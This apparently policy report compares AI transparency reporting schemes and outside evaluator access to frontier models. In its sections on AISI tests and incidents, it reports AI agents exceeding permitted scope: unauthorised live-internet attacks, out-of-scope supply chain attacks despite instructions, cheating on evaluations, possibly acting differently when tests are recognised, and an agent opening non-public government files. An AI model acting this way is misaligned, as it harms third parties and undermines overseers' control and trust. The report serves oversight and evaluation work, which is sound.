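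Several questions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* now relate to promises made elsewhere. Companies explain how they set thresholds for severe risks, and a note to that question refers to the Seoul commitments. They also state whether any national AI institute takes part in their testing. Two other questions repeat the New Delhi pledges on publishing usage data and testing models in more languages. Readers can therefore use a completed form as a rough guide to whether a company says it is keeping those promises.

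Tick-box answers are easier to count but no more informative. A ticked box for "independent third-party red teaming" could mean a month's work by twenty specialists or an afternoon's work by two. Respondents are not asked for a score in any of the questions on risk, testing or security. Bogen and colleagues had recommended quantitative measures and a record of which answers an independent auditor had checked, but the new questions on testing and security require neither.

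The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged by the launch to file on the new form. By the end of November, it had published 35 reports from 2026, most of them on 2 October. Many of the newcomers are small French firms that use AI or build products on it, so the scheme is growing faster among those companies than among frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed again, and Cohere filed for the first time. Google has probably filed again too, although the listing is unclear. Amazon and Mistral AI had pledged to file, but the OECD had published no 2026 report from either. Amazon's only report is from October 2025, so the OECD could now remove the company from the listing for missing the yearly deadline.

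### The EU's notice, framework and model report

Developers send three documents to the European Commission. The first is a notice, which the AI Act requires within two weeks of a model meeting the test for systemic risk, or of the developer learning that it will. The test depends on the amount of computing used in training, so a developer often knows months before release that its model will meet it. The developer can argue in the notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

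The other two documents come from the code of practice, so a signatory has *promised* them as its way of meeting the Act's requirements. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a signatory to finish its safety framework within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The signatory must then send the full text to the Commission's AI Office within five business days.

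Besides risk tiers and their safeguards, the framework must identify who is responsible and estimate when the signatory will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. Few companies would want a competitor to read that estimate, but it gives the regulator time to prepare. At least once a year, the signatory reviews whether it has followed its framework and records any failures to do so.

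The **model report** covers one model and contains much more evidence than the OECD's form requires:

- All relevant test results, with the methods, the scoring, any human comparison, and how the testers brought out the model's full ability.
- At least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office requests them.
- The safeguards and their limitations, the security measures, and any available reports by outside evaluators.
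- A general description of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.
- Any advance that changes the wider risk, such as a new design that makes training much cheaper.

Requiring random samples prevents a company from picking the five examples in which its model did worst at something dangerous.

A signatory must deliver the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a short interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The company updates the report when its case for the model's safety weakens, for example after a serious incident. It also updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

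Companies may redact the model report only where national security law requires it. An American developer would therefore leave out any classified results from its nuclear-risk tests. Companies must give the AI Office everything else in full, including commercially valuable technical advances, and the Act requires officials to keep it confidential. Signatories have to publish at most a summary, and only "as necessary". The EU scheme thus gives one regulator a lot of information and everyone else very little, which is almost the reverse of the OECD's scheme.

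### Who signed, and who did not

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that the code had 26 early signatories. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety and security chapter, not those on transparency and copyright.

| Developer | OECD report, 2025 | OECD report, 2026 | EU code |
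|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Filed | Filed | Signed |
| Google | Filed | Probably filed | Signed |
| Amazon | Filed | Pledged, not listed by end of November | Signed |
| Cohere | No | Filed | Signed |
| Mistral AI | No | Pledged, not listed by end of November | Signed |
| xAI | No | No | Safety and security chapter only |
| Meta | No | No | Refused |
| Chinese developers | Not eligible | Not eligible | None listed |

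Meta refused to sign the code, saying that it restricts innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path. The European Commission does list Meta among the companies that committed to a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content. Because Meta has to show that it complies with the Act without using an agreed format, outsiders will find its evidence harder to compare with that of the signatories. Signing does not guarantee compliance, since the code states that even following it is not conclusive evidence.

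### What the Commission has asked for

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it first used them later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent outside testing, and how companies monitor models already on the market. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

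The Commission did not name the recipients. A news agency report, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both had admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. It described the replies as about safety and security, so it is unclear how many companies received each set of questions. The requests do not mean the Commission has found a breach.

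A reply to one of these requests has more serious legal consequences than a voluntary report, because a company can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of the model. A company with poor safeguards can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

It is less clear whether the Commission can check what companies report. In May 2026, it still had no hands-on access to the most advanced models, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. It has since begun building its own secure test environments, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September. It also added 38 people to the AI Office when enforcement began, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.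 That is a useful start, but those staff have to cover companies from start-ups to OpenAI.

### What California and New York require

California's frontier AI law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, as well as a transparency report when or before they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of "catastrophic risk", give the results and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The companies must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public does not see these summaries.

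New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Until then, developers can prepare to meet its publication requirement, but nobody can enforce it. Both states' laws, like the EU code, also set deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

A California law limits what developers can say in every other document in this section. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, or about how they manage it, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. The ban extends beyond the reports the law requires. On a plain reading, it would cover such a statement on the OECD's form, although no court seems to have tested this.

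### One cyber result in five documents

Suppose Northmere, the fictional developer from earlier sections, is large enough for all these rules to apply. It wants to avoid writing everything five times, so it keeps a master file with one entry for each test. This *proposed* entry records a cyber test:

> Cyber test 7 ran from 12 to 23 October 2026 and used forty private simulations of company networks. Model version 4.2 had a command line but no internet access, and its safeguards were off except where stated. Working alone, the model took full control of 14 networks (35%). With a human operator choosing targets and correcting its mistakes, it took control of 22 (55%). Six professional security testers, each with the same time limit, averaged 18 (45%). With safeguards on, the model and operator took control of one (2.5%). An outside evaluator repeated ten of the simulations and got the same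 result in nine. Only Northmere and government bodies have access to the transcripts.

The table shows where the result goes.

| Document | Where it belongs | What the reader gets | When | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD form, version 2.0 | Questions 1 and 2 on thresholds and test methods; 15A on published results; 16 on who receives results | Ticked boxes, short explanations and links; a score only if Northmere volunteers it | Yearly | The public |
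| EU model report | Test results under cyber offence | All the scores, the methods, the human comparison and at least five random samples | By the time of market release, then updates | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| California transparency report | Summary and results of the catastrophic-risk assessment | The conclusion, the main results and the evaluator's role | At or before release | The public |
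| New York's published report, from 2027 | The equivalent part of the report | Much the same as in California | At or before release | The public |
| System card | Section on cyber risk | Whatever Northmere chooses, ideally the scores and the human comparison | Usually at release | The public |

The facts in the entry can serve all five documents. The master file should also give the exact model version and date each time, because the documents come out on different schedules. Northmere's October result might not reach the OECD until autumn 2027, when the company could be selling a different model. A reader who found different scores in two documents would need the version numbers to tell whether the scores conflict or come from different versions.

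A company can't copy the verdict so easily, because the definitions differ. California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The part about cyberattacks covers attacks the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so the 35% score, from the model working alone, matters most there. The EU code's definition of cyber offence includes helping human attackers, so the 55% score matters at least as much under the code.

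Northmere could truthfully write in California that its model did worse than the professionals when working alone. But using that sentence as the main conclusion of its EU report would hide that the model beat them when a person helped it. The OECD lets each company decide which risks are "unreasonable", so Northmere could report either verdict there. The safest approach is to copy the facts into every document, write each verdict separately under the definition that applies, and publish both scores in the system card.

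The training compute thresholds also differ. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is covered by the EU's rules for systemic risk but falls below California's threshold, so its developer might have to give the EU a full model report without having to disclose anything about the same test in California.

Developers can build such a file from existing material. The evaluator METR (2025) has put a sample safety framework in the public domain, based on the EU code and including a section on model reports. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches leading companies' published documents to each safety measure in the code's third draft. The mapping predates the final text, so a company would have to check each entry before relying on it.

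### Unverified prose, or a baseline

These reports are easy to criticize because each company writes about itself, the OECD publishes the text without checking it, and the answers are often too vague to be proved false. Bogen and colleagues warn that readers and companies may come to see the exercise as public relations. The companies with the most to hide can also decline to report. Meta and xAI are absent from the OECD's scheme, which shows that a large developer can stay out without penalty.

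Defenders reply that a shared set of questions creates a baseline that others can test and build on. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the EU's safety chapter may indicate the norms that shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, found some sign of this already. The first OECD reports varied widely, but many companies cited EU law as an influence on how they govern AI, though this does not show that they follow it.

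The defence is strongest where someone has the power to act on a missing or false answer. The Commission could send its second set of requests because the Act requires companies to publish a specific document, and anyone could see which ones had not. It is just as easy to see who has not submitted the OECD's form, but nothing happens to them.

Even a voluntary answer can be useful if it is specific enough to be contradicted. Question 8 of the new OECD form covers the security of test environments, with boxes for isolating them from outside networks and restricting internet access. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed reports in 2026, and both disclosed that year that models under test had attacked other companies. Anyone can now compare their answers with those later disclosures. A company would have to explain any mismatch, though the explanation might be innocent, such as a single badly configured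 environment.

This kind of checking depends on outsiders having time to do it, and it usually happens after something has gone wrong. The OECD could make it easier by adding two fields to each answer on testing or security, one for the main number and one for who checked it, with "nobody" as an acceptable entry. Companies can already put both in the form's free-text boxes, and a company that has passed an outside review has an obvious reason to do so.

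## Giving government institutes and outside evaluators access to models

A company that fills in the OECD's form describes its own tests. Outsiders can check that description most directly by testing the model themselves, preferably before release, when the developer can still change its plans. The British and American institutes already test models before release under voluntary agreements, but no law in either country requires developers to allow it. EU law, by contrast, lets the Commission evaluate a model itself. Signatories of the EU's code of practice have also promised outside evaluators "appropriate" access, though the code does not say what counts as appropriate.

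### From agreement to publication

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute early access to significant new models, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI and Anthropic sign AI safety deals with US government*. In April of that year, the British and American institutes had agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, AISI announced. Each test still needs its own terms, which should specify the model version the institute will get, how deeply and for how long it may test it, who may read the results, and whom the testers should call if something goes wrong.

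Developers keep changing a model until its release, so it matters which version outside testers receive. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, as well as the final launch candidates. An early checkpoint gives testers more time, but its scores may not apply to the finished product. If a company supplies both, testers can do most of their work early and then repeat a few tests on the launch candidate to see whether the results still hold.

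Testers often get very little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, testers can run the tests they already have and find obvious weaknesses, but they can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones. The problem has grown as models do longer tasks. A single attempt at AISI's hardest cyber test took OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a median of 42.6 hours, so a tester who found a fault in the set-up on the third day would barely have time to start again.

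The testers then report to the developer, ideally while it can still fix what they found. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's team first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have given an attacker control of the computer session. CAISI had seen the product before launch but attacked the released version, which is a good reason for an agreement to continue after release.

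The public learns much less. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that AISI had tested 22 models, which it did not name, and had published two detailed evaluations. AISI has published more since, but developers still decide how prominently to report an outsider's findings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement omitted outside findings of misbehaviour that the model's system card described.

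Results can also arrive late. AISI published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December 2026, two weeks after the model's release, although OpenAI says the institute had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. Until then, customers used the model without knowing what the institute had found. To close that gap, this report proposes that institutes publish a short statement on release day and the full report later, though an institute might reasonably refuse if its analysis were unfinished.

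### What each depth of access can reveal

If a model completes a task in a test, that proves it can do the task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have prompted it badly or stopped too soon. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore describes test results as a lower bound on ability. Deeper access helps testers raise that bound closer to the model's actual ability, but it also exposes more of what the developer wants to protect.

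| Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | How the product treats its users, and whether known tricks defeat its safeguards | Abilities that the safeguards hide | Little that a customer could not learn |
| Queries with safeguards switched off | Much of the model's underlying ability | Abilities that need unusual prompting | Hazardous answers |
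| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes before answering | Whether a low score reflects refusal, inability or deliberate underperformance | Anything the model does not write down | Material for distillation |
| Probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word | More precise estimates from fewer attempts | Behaviour outside the chosen questions | Clues to the model's size and design |
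| Fine-tuning, or further training on the testers' data | Abilities that safety training has suppressed | Whatever the testers lack the data or skill to bring out | Methods for removing safeguards |
| Full view of the model's internal calculations | Hidden behaviour that no question triggered | Anything researchers cannot yet interpret | In the worst case, enough to reconstruct parts of the model |

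Charnock and Tlaie's group proposes three access levels, calling the first three rows black-box, the next two grey-box and the last white-box. It matches these levels to phrases in the EU code, counting black-box access with minimal information as "best practice", grey-box as "the state of the art" and white-box as "more innovative". This is the group's own reading of the code, and it is generous to companies, which could claim best practice while offering the shallowest access. The group considers that level suitable for minor updates and low-risk models. Developers can give even white-box access without handing over the weights, by keeping them on their own servers and letting testers send instructions through an interface.

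One kind of access cannot always replace another. A detailed description of the training data will not reveal a hidden trigger that someone planted in the model. Testers who have only a few days can make little use of full access to the model's internals. They also need to know how the developer will deploy the model, including its tools and standing instructions, because these affect what it can do.

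Evaluators often get only black-box access, though that access has broadened. AISI can switch off developers' cyber filters. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Switching off safeguards and reading raw reasoning are therefore *practised*, while routine white-box testing by outsiders is still mostly *proposed*.

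### What AISI's cyber tests measured

In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without its cyber safeguards and explicitly instructed it to attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test, one of which required the model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

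The second kind was a simulated attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps across them. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (word-sized pieces of text) per attempt, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result shows that it could attack small, weakly defended networks, but doesn't establish that it could break into a well-defended one, such as a bank's.

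Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

A month later AISI tested a newer checkpoint. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be due to chance. With ten attempts each, two equally capable versions that each succeeded in a little under half of their attempts would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Completing Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, since no model had done it before. The retest also shows how quickly a verdict can go out of date when it does not name the checkpoint.

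AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The network had no planted route for an attacker, and the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would breach it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

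Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's many caveats. Nobody was defending the network, AISI had turned off a standard Windows protection for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. These caveats weaken any claim about attacks on real companies. They matter less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol if, as seems likely, all three models faced the same network. A developer that received only the headline score could not judge which conclusions the caveats weaken, so an institute's report to the developer should describe faults in the test as fully as faults in the model.

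### Joint tests across borders

The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* reports that Claude matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences when it had access to biological software. Publicly known tricks defeated Claude's safeguards in most cases. In July 2026 the two institutes examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model with openly available weights, and concluded that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability. They did not need the developer's agreement, but they could not run the test until the weights were public.

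The ten-member international network has run its own exercises, mainly to learn how to test models. In the first, in November 2024, experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its command of several languages, and whether its answers stuck to a text it had been given. Small differences in method changed the model's scores.

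Singapore led the second exercise, in which participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as privacy, crime and attempts to bypass safeguards. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the differences varied by type of harm. Part of the difference came from the measurement, because literal translations could lose their local meaning and the AI models that graded the answers did not always agree with human reviewers. The results are therefore a poor basis for ranking languages or countries.

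The third exercise, which AISI described in July 2025, tested AI agents on tasks involving leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. Again, the participants cared more about method than about scores.

The exercises showed that a safeguard tested in English may be weaker in Kiswahili, and that two institutes can honestly report different results for the same model. Developers can help make results comparable by sending every institute the same settings and instructions. The exercises have not given the network's smaller members access to unreleased models, since the first two used models whose weights anyone could download.

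### Protecting the model during a test

To protect the weights, most tests leave them on the developer's servers. The institute connects through temporary accounts, and a log records what each tester does. When testers need internal documents or deeper access, they can work on the developer's premises, using its computers. Both arrangements are in use. Working on site makes copying harder, but it also lets the developer watch the testers and learn what they ask.

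That is a problem for a government institute whose questions draw on secret knowledge. A **secure enclave** could protect both sides by processing data in a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot read. The developer loads the model, the institute loads its questions, and only results that both have approved come out. The hardware also produces a signed record of which program it ran. OpenMined, a non-profit, piloted this with Anthropic and AISI in 2024, using harmless stand-ins for the real model and questions.

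Enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and Charnock and Tlaie's group thinks they need to become easier to operate before they are widely used. The parties also have to agree on what output the enclave releases. Releasing only a score would protect the model best, but testers usually need to read transcripts to notice cheating, which AISI found in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

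Cryptographers offer another approach, called a **zero-knowledge proof**. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, runs the test, and produces a mathematical proof that a model with that fingerprint gave the stated answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. This would stop a company from inventing a score or testing a different model. It would not show that the test questions were good. To show that customers get the same model, the company would also have to prove that its public service uses weights with the same fingerprint. Researchers have demonstrated such proofs, but they still require too much computation for reliable use on large models, so their use on frontier models is only *proposed*.

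### When the test itself is dangerous

A test designed to bring out dangerous behaviour can cause that behaviour outside the test environment. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 attempts by seven models. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm, though in several cases human vigilance prevented it.

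AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It wanted them to be able to download tools as a human attacker would, and had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. It had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran. Some instructions wrongly led the agents to believe that they could not finish the task within its limits. The agents also had no clear rules about using the internet, as OpenAI says in its own account. AISI says it does not know how far the agents understood that their actions were real.

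AISI has since tightened network controls and is introducing live monitoring and extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also plans an independent review by METR. These are sensible minimum conditions for any outside cyber test, and a developer should ask for them in the contract before it switches off a filter. The contract should also specify who can stop a test at night and how quickly each side must report an incident to the other. Developers should apply the same safeguards to their own tests, which also went wrong that summer.

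Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of its models and later resumed them. A halt is justified when nobody knows whether the tests are safe, but while it lasts the public loses an independent check on the models that caused the concern. Developers and institutes could limit that loss by agreeing in advance on what would have to change before tests restart.

By September AISI was studying the same kind of behaviour in a simulated internet. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, again without the filters, and recorded how often the model attacked software outside the permitted scope to reach its target. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra occasionally did this even after AISI rewrote the instructions to define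 the scope more clearly. It often asked permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

The test put no real system at risk, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a simulation, which is less of a problem in live tests. This could raise or lower the measured rate, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this in the real world. The comparison between models is more reliable, provided they are about equally good at recognising simulations.

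### Evaluators inside the company

Testing a finished model reveals little about how the company trained it, what the model did inside the company, or whether managers listened to warnings. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its main arrangement for outside evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-level system with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle see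 less but can publish without approval, while those at the bottom, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out two of the agreements. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms of all four.

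| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can redact certain categories of information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
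| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | One training run; a broader review awaits agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

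OpenAI's evaluators get unusual access, including source code, training data and unreleased models. But employees can normally also talk to any colleague and read internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to interview staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. As thezvi observes, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The November programme is a useful pilot but does not yet fulfil Altman's promise.

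Short visits also limit what outside evaluators can do. Three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the researchers reported these limits themselves.

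### Who controls the findings

For the first major report from inside Anthropic, embedded evaluators from METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR concluded that the company's models had made about two years of progress in one year, measured at the earlier pace. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders could not have established this by questioning a released model, though readers of the report still cannot see everything the evaluators saw.

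METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by explaining that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to give its main conclusions, and it listed the important gaps. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment, which is much broader than the limited categories of redaction it announced on 15 October. This may be because the work had begun before then.

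Anthropic's reason is serious, because details of how to speed up AI research are among the most valuable things a rival could learn, and publishing them could intensify the race that worries METR. But readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by its own account, often had several plausible interpretations. One *proposed* solution is for a second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality, to read the full evidence and publish only whether it agrees. This would add much more assurance than another page of redacted text.

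Evaluators' right to publish was contested from the start. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full reports. Some existing contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI already comes closer to the limited redaction right proposed for embedded evaluators. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

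Evaluators can also lose independence by taking money from the companies they evaluate. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and computing credit, as its *Featured Research* discloses. It has criticised a company that gave it access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

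Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, was Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, is in a weaker position. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer with which they have other significant business. Anthropic also says evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it would have a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing a partner.

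Even an evaluator that a company does not pay depends on it for future access to its models. The same is true of government institutes where access is voluntary, though a state can threaten to require access by law. This dependence would be less of a threat to evaluators' impartiality if the company appointed several of them for fixed terms and agreed not to end any term early because of a finding.

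### Countries without an institute or without access

Most countries have no AI safety institute, and neither network membership nor the Seoul commitments entitle a government to access an unreleased model. A government without it can buy ordinary access after release, but safeguards then hide the model's full ability, and query limits may leave testers with too few results to draw a conclusion.

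A government that doesn't test a model itself can rely on another country's institute. AISI has agreements with several partners, including one to share research findings with Australia's institute. This requires the developer to let the testing institute pass on its results, so the contract should specify which countries may receive them and in how much detail. This proposed clause has little downside, because the verdict and main caveats are usually harmless to share.

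Evaluations by another country's institute still leave gaps. Kenya's government can learn a lot about its own networks from AISI's cyber tests, but not whether the model's safeguards work in Kiswahili. A developer could offer institutes in other regions a few supervised days to test a near-final model in local languages and against local laws, with the safeguards on and no access to internals. This would reveal almost nothing about how the developer built the model.

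## Warning others of threats and incidents across borders

A model can cause trouble in a country whose government has never tested it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Warnings like this one can travel by several routes, each with its own rules, and people often confuse them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May, separates three:

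| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing, usually before anything has gone wrong | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Several ways at once | One way, usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Parties | Developers, researchers, governments and civil society | The developer and a regulator | The developer's own teams, those affected, and any specialists or agencies they call in |
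| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and repairing it |
| Basis | Voluntary | Usually a legal duty | Mostly the developer's own plans |

Suppose Northmere, the fictional developer from earlier sections, discovers a new way to get past safety filters. Telling other developers about it is information sharing. If one of Northmere's agents breaks into a hospital's computers, the company may have to send a regulator an incident report. Shutting the agent down and helping the hospital check its systems is incident response.

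The Forum warns against treating information sharing between companies as if it were reporting to regulators. If telling a rival about a near miss automatically created a duty to report it to a regulator, company lawyers would advise everyone to keep quiet. The Forum also warns that requiring companies to send reports doesn't ensure that the recipients can act on them. It speaks for companies that would have to file the reports, so it has an interest in narrow definitions and long deadlines, but Australia's experience largely matched its second warning.

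### What developers tell each other

In March 2025 all the Forum's member companies signed a voluntary agreement to warn each other about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and corrupted training data.
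- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A warning might describe who is behind an attack, how it works and what technical traces it leaves.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

The third category is the most delicate, because a company that warns a rival about a new ability also reveals that the ability is achievable. The agreement therefore restricts what recipients may do with a warning. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including better safeguards, safety tests and plans for responding to incidents, all of which must serve safety or security. A company may use a rival's warning to fix a filter but not to make its product more capable. This is hard to enforce because nobody can prove which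 idea led to a later improvement.

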